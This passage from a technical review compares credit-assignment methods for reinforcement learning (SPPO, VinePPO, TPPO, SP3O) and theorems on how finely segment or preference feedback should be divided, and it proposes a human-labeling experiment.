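On 200 prompts, the solvability forecasts correlated only moderately (0.64) with the model's actual success rate. The value function predicted about 0.5 for problems that the model almost never solved, so a typical failure on them got about −0.5, when a perfect forecast would have given it almost 0. SPPO evidently works despite such errors, but they add noise.

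Wang and colleagues also tried the method on five standard control tasks, including a one-legged robot that hops. They first trained each policy to imitate successful runs, then gave it only a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each run, which could last up to 1,000 steps. SPPO matched or beat PPO on all five tasks, and PPO hardly improved on the hopping robot and mountain car tasks. This suggests a shared score can work even when each action changes the physical situation, at least if the policy already succeeds sometimes.

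SPPO needs a clear notion of success. Wang and colleagues leave open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer, to future research.

### Better forecasts inside the answer

PPO's poor forecasts can also be a reason to improve them. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced the value function with sampling. A language model can resume a solution from any point if given the text so far. At the start of each reasoning step, VinePPO has the model finish the solution nine times and uses the share of correct answers as the forecast. If three of nine attempts succeed from the start of a step and eight of nine succeed from its end, every token in that step gets the difference, 5/9, or about 0.56.

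The researchers trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two collections of math problems. VinePPO achieved higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both collections. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and twice as long with the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times as fast with the small model and 1.5 times as fast with the large one. VinePPO and PPO differed only in their forecasts, so the experiment isolates the benefit of assigning credit more accurately.

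Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether PPO's value function could pick the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, it did little better than chance. They therefore agree with SPPO's diagnosis of PPO but draw the opposite conclusion. SPPO's experiments didn't include VinePPO, whose extra sampling takes more compute as solutions get longer.

Later researchers tried to fix the value function without extra sampling. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, traced part of the problem to its training target. When the only reward comes at the end, the value function has to predict the same outcome at every token. Its average squared error for one answer is

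(average forecast − outcome)² + variance of the forecasts

If the forecasts are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the answer is correct, the mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31, where 0.06 is the variance of the forecasts. Three forecasts of 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25, so training on any single answer favors flat forecasts. The problem is worse for neighboring tokens, because the text up to each one is almost identical and training on them changes the network in nearly the same way.

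The remedy was to train the value function at only three or four positions in each answer, though it still made forecasts throughout. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this gave an average math accuracy of 45.6%, compared with 37.6% for PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain over PPO was only 2 percentage points. The positions had to be well spaced, since three random ones gave 36.6%. SPPO goes further and trains its value function only at the prompt, which leaves it with no forecasts for the rest of the answer.

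In October 2026, *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, compared its method directly with SPPO. Its value function keeps a running total of the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each token raises or lowers that total. If "Sydney" is three times as likely in failed answers as in successful ones at that point, it divides the odds by three, so a forecast of 0.5 drops to 0.25. Training uses only the final outcomes. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of math problems.

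| Method | 4B model, eight answers per prompt | 8B model, eight answers | 8B model, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% | 37.4% |
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% | – |
| SPPO | 35.6% | 38.0% | 37.3% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% | 44.9% |

SPPO did about as well as PPO here, even with one answer per prompt, the setting SPPO was designed for. The two teams also got opposite results with the new loss function. PPO collapsed with it in SPPO's experiments but improved with the same kind of loss in TPPO's. The results evidently depend a lot on the models and settings, and each team ran the comparison that favored its own method.

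TPPO's gains don't prove that it finds the decisive steps. In a controlled test, its forecasts moved in the right direction 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary value function with the same loss. The difference grew during full training, but some of the benefit may come from more accurate forecasts overall.

The case for finer credit also extends to agents that act over many turns. On simulated household and shopping tasks, *3SPO* (2026) reports that methods that credited each step separately clearly beat PPO, RLOO and GRPO, which credited whole runs. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) reports success rates 17 to 22 points above GRPO's on the household tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But in the usual setup, as Zhang describes it, an agent's action is its complete response in one turn. Training can therefore divide a long task into turns and still treat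 each response as a single action.

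## Theorems on how finely feedback should be divided

Experiments can test only a few ways of dividing a run or a response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) treated the number of pieces as a variable and proved how it affects learning.

In their model, a learner plays K episodes of H steps each. Every episode has m equal segments, and the learner gets one rating at the end of each segment. With m = 1 it gets a single rating for the whole run, and with m = H it gets one for every step. The researchers studied two kinds of rating. One is a sum, the total reward in the segment plus some random noise from each step. The other is a yes/no label, like a thumbs up or down, whose probability depends on the same total:

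P(yes) = logistic(sum of the rewards in the segment)

Each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max. The researchers measured learning regret, which is the total reward the learner loses over all K episodes compared with the best policy. (Segment regret, by contrast, describes the actions in a single clip.)

In Du and colleagues' driving example, annotators can more easily rate how a car crosses an intersection or parks than rate each turn of the wheel or the whole trip. More segments give the learner more information but require more ratings from people.

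### Long segments get the same answer every time

For yes/no labels, Du and colleagues designed an algorithm and proved an upper limit on its learning regret. The limit contains the factor

exp(H × r_max / 2m)

With H = 100 and r_max = 0.1, this factor is about 148 for m = 1, 2.7 for m = 5 and 1.6 for m = 10. They also proved that on some tasks, after enough episodes, every algorithm's regret contains nearly the same exponential factor.

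The cause is that the logistic curve is steep near zero and almost flat for large totals. Suppose one robot earns 0.1 at every step and another earns 0.09. Over 100 steps their totals are 10 and 9, so the chances of a thumbs up are 99.995% and 99.988%. Raters approve of both almost every time, so the learner can hardly tell which is better. Over 20 steps the totals are 2 and 1.8, and the chances are 88.1% and 85.8%. Large negative totals cause the same problem, because raters then disapprove of both almost every time.

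Du and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small task with nine states, five actions and 100 steps per episode. Over 30,000 episodes, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased. But r_max was 0.5, so the exponential factor was about 3.5 for 20 segments and 72 billion for one. A learner can't lose more reward than there is to earn, so at 72 billion the upper limit guarantees nothing. With one segment, the lower limit wouldn't apply until more than 10^21 episodes had passed. The experiment therefore agrees with the general pattern but can't check the exact exponential.

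### Very short segments are nearly coin flips

Cutting episodes into shorter segments reduces the exponential factor in the lower limit on regret but increases the √m factor. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.1, the product of the two factors is 148 for one segment, 6.1 for five, 5.2 for ten and 10.5 for 100.

The two robots show why. The table gives the number of labels typically needed for the worse robot's approval rate to be two standard errors below the better one's.

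| Segments per episode | Chance of yes, better robot | Chance of yes, worse robot | Labels needed | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 99.988% | 81,000 | 81,000 |
| 5 | 88.1% | 85.8% | 950 | 190 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 71.1% | 2,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 52.5% | 52.2% | 160,000 | 1,600 |

A label for a single step is nearly random for both robots, so it provides little information about either. Dividing an episode into ten segments instead of five requires about the same number of episodes but twice as many labels. The theorems count episodes, but anyone paying people to label would care at least as much about the number of labels.

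In this example, the robots differ equally at every step of the run. If they differed at only one step, a short segment containing that step would show the whole difference, and finer cuts would lose less. Du and colleagues focused on the exponential factor and didn't try to make the other factors exact, so their theorems don't identify a best number of segments.

### Sums work equally well at any length

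When the learner receives sums, the number of segments, m, hardly affects regret. The upper bound on regret grows with √(HK) and contains m only inside a logarithm, and the lower bound doesn't contain m.

Suppose the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 1. A rating of a whole 100-step run then has a standard deviation of 10. A rating of a ten-step segment has a standard deviation of about 3.2, but the sum of ten such ratings again has a standard deviation of 10. To choose the best policy, the learner only needs to know which one earns the highest total, and the extra ratings don't measure totals any more precisely. In an experiment with three states and 1,000 episodes, regret stayed almost the same for small numbers of segments and fell slightly for large ones.

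This result depends on noise building up step by step. If a person's error is instead about the same size for any segment, say 3 points, a single rating of the whole run would be off by about 3, while the sum of ten segment ratings would be off by about 9.5. In the yes/no model, the chance of a misleading answer depends only on the segment's total, not on how many steps produced it. Neither model accounts for the time labelers in 2017 needed just to understand very short clips, or for a viewer losing track of a long run.

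### Larger tasks and unequal cuts

Du and colleagues' limits grow with the number of possible states, which is enormous for text or camera images. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the list of states with d known features, such as a robot's speed and height. A step's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner has to find the weights. The limits depend on d instead of the number of states, but the pattern is the same. With yes/no labels, the upper limit includes the factor exp(H × r_max / 2m), and there is a matching lower limit when r_max is at least 0.5. With sums, m again hardly matters.

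Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each run after seeing it. In their analysis of yes/no labels, each segment of length ℓ adds roughly e^(ℓ × r_max) to a sum, and the limit on regret grows with the square root of that sum. One long segment can therefore outweigh all the others. With r_max = 0.1, two segments of 50 steps give a sum of about 300, while segments of 90 and 10 steps give about 8,100, which makes the limit about five times as high. For a given number of segments, the limit is lowest when they are equal in length.

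Liu and colleagues cut 24-step runs into four or six segments in their experiment. Equal segments gave the lowest regret, which generally rose as the cuts became more uneven. They leave open whether a better algorithm could gain from cutting according to what happens in the run. Their simulated rater judges any segment equally well, wherever it begins and ends, but a person would probably find a complete sentence easier to rate than the end of one sentence joined to the start of the next.

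### When a total is as good as a reward for every step

If sums work equally well at any length, paying people to check every step may be unnecessary. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) examined how much worse a learner does when it trains on a fixed collection of past runs labeled only with each run's total reward instead of the reward for every step.

Their method splits the runs into two halves. It uses the first half to find step rewards whose sums best match the totals. It then fills in these rewards on the second half and passes the result to any standard algorithm that expects a reward for every step. Filling in the rewards adds an error of at most roughly

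H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / number of runs)

Here C measures how well the data cover what a new policy might do. If a policy takes some action in some state four times as often as the data do, C is at least 4. The error shrinks with more runs, and the number of runs needed grows with the cube of H rather than exponentially. In this sense, Jia and colleagues conclude that totals are statistically no harder to learn from than step rewards, although runs twice as long could require eight times as much data.

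The theorem requires the data to cover every state and action that the policies under consideration would use. The true reward function must be one of the candidates, and a run's total reward must be the sum of its step rewards. Each state must also contain everything about the past that affects what happens next.

The result is surprising because errors in the step rewards can cancel within a total, as they do in potential shaping. Suppose a van can reach a junction by road A or B and leave by road C or D. The data contain the routes A–C, A–D and B–C, and the learned rewards give each the right total. If the reward for A is 5 too high, those for C and D must both be 5 too low, so the reward for B must be 5 too high. The errors therefore also cancel on the route B–D, which is not in the data. Routes that share a junction constrain one another, just as overlapping clips do.

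Shared states also reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the data come from a van that turns left or right at random at each of 20 junctions, and both turns lead to the same next junction. The best policy always turns left. Each left turn appears in half the runs, so C is 2, but the van turns left every time in only about one run in a million. The limit depends on the 2, whereas the limit from a simpler analysis based on complete runs would depend on the million.

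In text, two different openings never lead to the same state, because a language model's state is everything it has written so far. A model can reach the last state of a response only by writing every earlier token exactly. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering states and actions then essentially means covering complete responses, which removes most of the advantage. A reward model may still treat similar texts alike, but C is calculated as if they were unrelated. The theorem suits robots better, because they can reach the same position in many ways.

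### Learners that collect their own data

Jia and colleagues left open what happens when a learner has to explore. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) answered this in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* for tasks where one fixed mix of states and actions covers everything the policies might do. Their bound for learning from total rewards is only about a factor of H, the number of steps in a run, worse than an established bound for learning from step rewards. They proved a similar result for comparisons between complete runs.

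The learner has to explore in the right way, though. If it first fits a reward function to the totals and then relies on that function to decide what to try, it can get stuck in a region where it never sees data that would correct its mistake. The algorithm in these proofs instead chooses the reward function and the value forecasts together, favoring combinations that predict high rewards while still fitting the data.

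Without good coverage, learning from totals can take far more episodes than learning from step rewards, even when the episodes are short. The same paper constructs tasks with only two steps and d features, in which the reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the features. With step rewards, the number of episodes needed grows with d², so doubling d roughly quadruples it. With totals, the number grows exponentially with d, so doubling d roughly squares it.

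### Comparisons depend on the gap between two samples

The yes/no labels in the segment theorems rate one segment against a fixed standard, but people who label robot clips or chatbot answers usually compare two samples. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two samples' totals, so two long, successful runs land on the flat part of the curve only if one is much better than the other.

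Comparing runs directly, instead of rating them separately, can reverse the advice about length. If labelers compare complete runs by the two robots from the table, with totals of 10 and 9, they prefer the better one 73% of the time. Fewer than 20 comparisons would be enough to identify it, compared with 81,000 separate ratings. If they compare ten-step pieces instead, the totals differ by only 0.1, they prefer the better robot 52.5% of the time, and identifying it takes about 1,600 comparisons. Cutting the runs would help only if the complete runs were so unequal that the same robot won every time.

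Theorems about comparisons usually allow for that worst case. Jia and colleagues' limit for comparisons contains the factor e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total. When V = 5, this factor is about 22,000. They call this exponential dependence a fundamental property of the Bradley–Terry model. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues found a similar factor for trajectories and proposed having people compare single actions instead. The labelers would judge each action by its optimal advantage, the negative of its regret. The number of comparisons needed then depends on the largest advantage, which can be much smaller than the largest total.

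Even when people compare whole responses, a better choice of pairs can keep the number of comparisons needed from growing exponentially with the range of scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that comparing a response with a much worse one reveals little about how good it is. Suppose two responses score 6 and 5. Against a response that scores 0, they win 99.8% and 99.3% of the time, so the results barely distinguish them. Compared with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time. The researchers' algorithm therefore draws the second response in each pair from a recent version of the model and updates that version at intervals. They proved that the number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially with the range of scores, although earlier researchers had suspected that exponential growth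 was unavoidable.

### Scores that don't grow with length

The exponential factor for ratings also depends on the assumption that longer behavior can earn more reward. This makes sense for a robot that collects reward at every step, but a 2,000-token answer isn't 20 times as good as a 100-token one. Suppose a response's score always lies between −3 and 3, and no token can contribute more than an equal share. The factor for one rating of the whole response is then exp(3/2), or about 4.5, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. Cutting it into ten segments would lower the factor to about 1.2 but raise √m from 1 to 3.2. The product would fall only from 4.5 to 3.7, and people would have to give ten times as many ratings.

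A response's score is also probably not a sum of separate contributions from its segments, since an omission doesn't belong to any segment. If the reward arrives only when the response is complete, the yes/no model predicts that yes and no are equally likely for every earlier segment, which is the same problem partial return has with unfinished fragments. The segment theorems don't cover people who judge an opening by how it is likely to continue.

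## One segment method tried on robots and on a language model

In August 2026, Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O (segment pairwise proximal policy optimization) on simulated robots and a language model, each time against methods that compare full-length behavior. SP3O learns from choices between segments without a reward model or a value function.

SP3O builds on P3O, which Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. P3O treats a whole response as one action and learns only from the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. Labels leave a constant undetermined in the scores for each prompt, and taking the difference cancels it. P3O needs both responses to start from the same prompt and assumes that an action has only one possible result. SP3O drops both restrictions, so it can compare segments from different points in different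 runs.

### A guess about what comes next

Assmus and colleagues assume that a labeler considers the reward inside a segment and also guesses how much the current policy will collect afterwards:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(worth of A − worth of B)

worth = discounted rewards of the first L − 1 steps + γ^(L−1) × guess from the last step onward

L is the number of steps in the segment. The guess can be wrong by up to ν (nu) in either direction. Partial return leaves out the guess. Segment regret compares actions with optimal ones.

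Suppose γ is 0.9 and a labeler compares two three-step clips of a walking robot. In clip A, the robot collects 1 point in each of the first two steps but leans so far forward that the labeler expects only 2 points from the last step onward. In clip B, it collects 0.5 points in each of the first two steps and stays upright, so the labeler expects 6 points from the last step onward. A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52 and B is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.81, so the labeler picks B 91% of the time. If the labeler counted only the points from the first two steps, they would pick A 72% of the time.

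A wrong guess matters a lot in such short clips. If the labeler expects 3 points too few from B, B's worth drops to 3.38 and the choice becomes nearly even. In a 30-step clip, the same mistake would change B's worth by only 0.14, because γ^(L−1) is 0.05 instead of 0.81.

Unlike regret, this formula doesn't adjust for how good the starting situation was. A clip that starts with the robot on its back will usually lose to one that starts in mid-stride, however well the robot tries to get up. This adds noise to training but doesn't favor the wrong actions on average, because good and bad attempts to get up start from the same poor position.

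### From votes to an update

At each update, the current policy produces several runs. The program cuts them into segments, pairs the segments at random and collects many votes on each pair. If 35 of 50 votes go to segment A, the estimated probability that a voter prefers A is 0.7. Reversing the logistic formula gives a difference in worth of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

SP3O uses this number in place of P3O's difference in scores. It makes every action in A more likely and every action in B less likely, and it clips large changes as PPO does. A wasted step in a winning segment therefore gets as much credit as a good one, but in a 20-step segment only 20 steps share the credit, compared with 1,000 in a long run.

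Assmus and colleagues proved that a policy can be trained on segments instead of complete runs. Their proof treats each segment as a small task whose last step gives all the reward the policy would go on to collect. Improving the policy on these small tasks changes it in the same direction as improving it on the full task, and only the size of the change differs. The result requires that the segments come from the current policy and that the values for what follows them are correct.

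### How long a segment should be

With a fixed number of steps to show people, longer segments reduce the weight of the guess but leave fewer segments to learn from. Assmus and colleagues combined these effects in a limit on the error in estimating a policy's value. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

where N is the number of steps shown per update, enough for N/2L pairs. The first term is the sampling error, and the second is the error from wrong guesses.

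Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 no run can be worth more than 10. The table uses N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ν = 10. This value of ν allows for labelers who know nothing about the future.

| Segment length L | Pairs | Sampling error | Error from guesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 10.00 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 125 | 1.21 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
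| 100 | 50 | 1.92 | 0.0003 | 1.9 |

For single steps, the limit is larger than the whole range of possible values, so it guarantees nothing. The total is lowest for segments of 41 steps. With a tenth of the budget the best length falls to 29 steps, and with ten times the budget it rises to 54, because a larger budget reduces the sampling error but not the error from guesses. With better labelers, whose guesses are wrong by at most 1 instead of 10, the best length drops from 41 to 15.

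These numbers illustrate the trade-off, but they can't be used directly to plan a labeling project. The formula assumes that the learner receives each segment's worth as a number, whereas a labeler only picks the better segment. It also leaves out the exponential penalty for long segments that Du and colleagues found for yes/no ratings of single segments. Finally, it allows for the worst case, in which all the guesses are wrong in the same direction. But if a labeler overrates every future by the same amount, the error cancels in a comparison of two segments of equal length.

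Counting steps also underestimates the work of judging short segments. The formula treats a one-step segment as a fortieth of the work of a 40-step one. But Christiano and colleagues found that people needed time to understand even a very short clip, so the best length for a fixed number of paid hours is probably longer than the formula suggests.

The formula can't be applied directly to most language model training, which uses no discount (γ = 1). The first term is then infinite, and the second stays at ν at any segment length. Only a segment that runs to the end of the response would avoid the error from guesses, because nothing follows it.

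### Robots and longer runs

In the robot experiments, SP3O used segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps. Assmus and colleagues compared it with P3O, Online DPO and ZPG, which all use complete runs. Online DPO applies DPO to fresh samples from the current policy. ZPG makes small random changes to the policy and moves it toward the versions that win comparisons.

Each method updated its policy 100 times. The researchers repeated every condition 100 times and measured the average reward per step. The table shows how this average changed as they made the runs longer.

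| Task | SP3O | P3O | Online DPO | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Flat | Rose | Fell |
| HalfCheetah | Flat | Flat | Fell | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

With the longest runs, SP3O beat every other method on every task with at least one of its three segment lengths. But this gave SP3O three chances to win, and a user would have to know in advance which length to choose. Comparing complete runs didn't always give worse results as the runs got longer, as Online DPO's results on Ant show. The researchers left out tasks in which runs often end early, so the results don't cover robots that regularly fall and stop.

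A script with access to the true reward produced all the labels. The researchers gave SP3O and P3O the same number of steps to compare, but the two methods used very different numbers of answers. P3O compared 45 pairs of complete runs per update. The table shows how the numbers of answers differ for the same total number of steps when each run has 1,000 steps and each pair gets 50 votes from the script.

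| Unit | Pairs per update | Votes per update | Share of worth after the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run | 45 | 2,250 | – |
| 50 steps | 900 | 45,000 | 61% |
| 20 steps | 2,250 | 112,500 | 82% |
| 5 steps | 9,000 | 450,000 | 95% |

With 20-step segments, 100 updates require more than 11 million votes. At three seconds per vote, that is over 9,000 hours of work. By comparison, the 2017 robot experiments used 700 human answers per task. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O is practical only where feedback is easy to get, and suggest using rules or AI models to supply it.

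The last column shows a bigger difference from human labeling. Instead of guessing about the future, the script used the reward that the robot actually collected in the rest of the run. The percentages assume a steady reward, γ = 0.99 (the value for Ant and HalfCheetah) and a segment far from the end of the run. For a five-step segment, about 95% of what the script judged happened after the segment ended. A person who saw only those five steps would have to guess that part.

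People might not even be able to tell what the robot is doing in a five-step clip, which lasts between an eighth and half a second at the frame rates of the 2017 experiments. In a human study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), the researchers decided that 50-step clips were too short to judge behavior and used clips of up to 200 steps. They didn't go much longer because long clips tend to make reward learning harder. Their participants rated clips instead of comparing them, but would have had the same trouble following a five-step clip.

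People may also judge clips by something other than the true reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes robot comparisons in which most labelers preferred the clip with the lower true return, even though the screen showed both returns. The higher-scoring movement could look clumsy or indirect. A script that always picks the clip with the higher return can't reproduce these choices.

### The best length rises with the budget

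Assmus and colleagues tested their trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with runs of 1,000 steps. They tried segment lengths of every multiple of five from 5 to 40 steps. They tested these at six budgets, from a sixteenth of the main experiment's budget to double it, or roughly 5,600 to 180,000 steps shown per update. They averaged the results over 4,000 repetitions, enough to detect small differences.

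The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts. This also fits the 2017 finding that longer clips help more per clip but less per frame. The July 2026 experiment by Adikari and colleagues can't test this prediction because it held the number of comparisons constant rather than the number of steps.

The cause of the HalfCheetah result is less clear. In the formula, a larger budget favors longer segments because wrong guesses never average out. Instead of making such guesses, the script used rewards from the rest of the run, which vary with luck and should mostly average out over many segments. The main experiment also reused each segment in about nine pairs, whereas the formula assumes independent segments. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the prediction but doesn't confirm the reason for it.

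### Sentences and continuations

For the language test, the researchers used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Wang and Komatsuzaki released in 2021 as *GPT-J-6B*. They trained it to continue provocative prompts with less toxic text. The labels came from Detoxify, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Detoxify's developers trained its classifiers on data from three contests in detecting toxic comments, according to the model page for Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*.

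In each training step, the model wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens for each of eight prompts. P3O and Online DPO compared the two continuations for each prompt. For SP3O, the program split the continuations at periods, question marks and exclamation marks, then paired the sentences at random. A sentence or continuation won if its toxicity was at least 0.05 lower than the other's. The program discarded closer pairs and, for the rest, recorded only which side won.

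Sentences were paired at random, so with eight prompts and eight sentences for each, only about one pair in nine would share a prompt. A harmless reply to a nasty prompt could easily lose to a harmless reply to a mild one. Since a language model can't choose its prompts, comparisons across prompts mainly add noise here.

SP3O still did about as well as P3O, so comparing sentences gave no clear advantage over comparing whole continuations at 64 tokens. Both methods reduced toxicity more than Online DPO for the same drift from the starting model.

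The researchers then let the model write 128 or 256 tokens. As the text got longer, SP3O needed fewer training steps to reach low toxicity, while P3O and Online DPO needed more, but each method's final trade-off between toxicity and drift stayed similar.

One explanation for P3O's slowdown is that it can penalize harmless text along with harmful text. If one insult appears at token 200 of an otherwise harmless continuation, P3O can make all 256 tokens less likely, while SP3O penalizes only the sentence with the insult. But SP3O also received more labels, though the number of tokens to read was about the same for both methods. With 16-token sentences, SP3O would get 32 pairs per training step for 64-token continuations and 128 for 256-token ones, before discarding close pairs. P3O would get at most eight at either length.

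The researchers measured toxicity on 64-token continuations in every case. The methods trained on 256 tokens therefore received much of their feedback on text past the point where the test stopped. Insults in that later text could still lead P3O to penalize the earlier tokens, which may have widened the gap.

In the 2023 toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, sentence rewards also worked faster than a single reward at the end, even though the continuations had at most 48 tokens. But their classifier took the earlier text into account, while the one in SP3O's test rated each sentence by itself.

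### Why toxicity is an easy case

The language test left out the guess about the future, which is the main new part of SP3O's preference model. The program marked the less toxic sentence as better, regardless of what came next. The theory also requires the current model as the reference, but the researchers kept using the original model because it worked better. The robot and language experiments therefore tested rather different versions of SP3O. In both, smaller units made training more efficient as behavior got longer, provided that judging those units took no effort.

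Toxicity suits this approach because a reader can usually recognize it in a single sentence, and few other qualities of text are as easy to judge that way. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), seeing a discussion's title and the previous comment significantly affected people's labels, but only in about 5% of comments in one data set. That is a narrow kind of context, though, and *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) argues that covert toxicity, which depends on implication, can't be recognized without context.

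Translation shows more clearly what people miss when they judge single sentences. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare human and machine translations of Chinese news. The translators saw either single sentences in random order or whole articles, and chose the version that better conveyed the original meaning. Excluding ties, they preferred the human version in 86 of 189 sentence comparisons and 104 of 178 article comparisons. Only the result for articles was statistically significant.

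In one article, the machine had translated the name of an app as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A translator who sees only one of these names may have no reason to object, but anyone who reads the whole article will notice the inconsistency. A model trained only on isolated sentences would get little feedback on this kind of error, however cheap the labels were. It would also get little feedback on an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, or an answer that leaves out the main point.

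Using GPT-J also limits what the experiment can show about current models. GPT-J dates from 2021 and continues text instead of answering requests, and its longest continuations here had only 256 tokens. Current models write answers many times as long, and a sentence in them often depends on a definition or result from several pages earlier. Labeling sentences could save more reading in these longer answers, but each sentence would also be harder to judge alone.

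### A test with people

A decisive experiment would give people the same number of paid hours to judge each unit, such as short clips or whole responses, then check which labels train the model that writes the best complete answers.

The model could answer questions about long documents in roughly 100, 400 or 1,600 tokens. Some labelers would judge a local quality, which text makes fewer false statements about the document. Others would judge a global quality, which text covers the main points in a sensible order without contradicting itself. For each task, separate groups would compare sentences, paragraphs and full answers. Both tasks would use the same answers, to ensure that any difference between the tasks' results came from the quality being judged and not from the topic.

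One sentence group should see only the sentence, as in SP3O's test, and another should also see the rest of the answer, because hiding the context is a separate choice from asking about a small unit. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) reports that displaying the whole document increased the time for judging a segment by up to 68%. But when raters could see the full text, the averages of their segment ratings approximated ratings of whole documents reasonably well.

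If each method were given 100 hours, people could make about 860 choices between two long answers at seven minutes each, or 18,000 choices between two isolated sentences at 20 seconds each. Allowing 68% more time for context would reduce the 18,000 to about 10,700. The experiment would show whether the larger number of choices makes up for how little each one covers.

Each labeler should judge a given text in only one condition, because someone who has read the full answer can't then judge one of its sentences as if it were new. In *BlonDe* (2021), for example, raters evaluated both isolated sentences and documents, but each rater saw different texts in the two conditions.

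SP3O needs new labels at every update, far more than people could supply, so the human experiment would train a reward model on each group's labels and use it to train the language model. Sentence labels could then help because people judge sentences better than whole answers, or only because the model receives its rewards earlier. Earlier experiments with marked errors had the same problem. The experiment should therefore use each reward model in two ways, once with rewards along the way and once with the same total at the end. If sentence labels help only when the rewards come early, a program could get the same benefit by dividing up whole-answer scores, without anyone labeling sentences.

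A separate group of people would then compare the trained models' complete answers without knowing which labels each model had learned from. This test should use complete answers even for models that learned from sentences, because users read complete answers.

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence about what to expect for false statements. In *LongEval*, they asked people whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. When people rated whole summaries of stories on a 100-point scale, their scores had an average standard deviation of 18.5. When people instead judged each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 6.8. Averaging many answers explains part of the drop, but people also had a more definite question to answer. Judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order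 as judging them all, which would save time on long answers.

For global qualities, it could also be useful to add a condition in which people still choose between complete answers but get help comparing the parts. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that splits two responses into short claims and links similar ones. In a study with 160 people, choices matched the answers in an existing preference data set 66.3% of the time with the tool and 61.6% without it, but each choice took 18 seconds longer with the tool. Shi and colleagues say the tool isn't well suited to judging coherence, tone or style, so it would probably help more with coverage than with structure.

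If SP3O's result holds when people do the labeling, sentence labels should do better than whole-answer labels on false statements, and the gap should grow as answers get longer. If sentence labels also do better on coverage and structure, at least when labelers can see the context, the case for whole-answer comparisons would be weak. If whole-answer labels do better on coverage and structure at every length, developers should choose the unit based on the quality they want to improve. If whole-answer labels do better even on false statements, SP3O's advantage on long text probably depended on a classifier that could judge thousands of sentences without needing time to read them.
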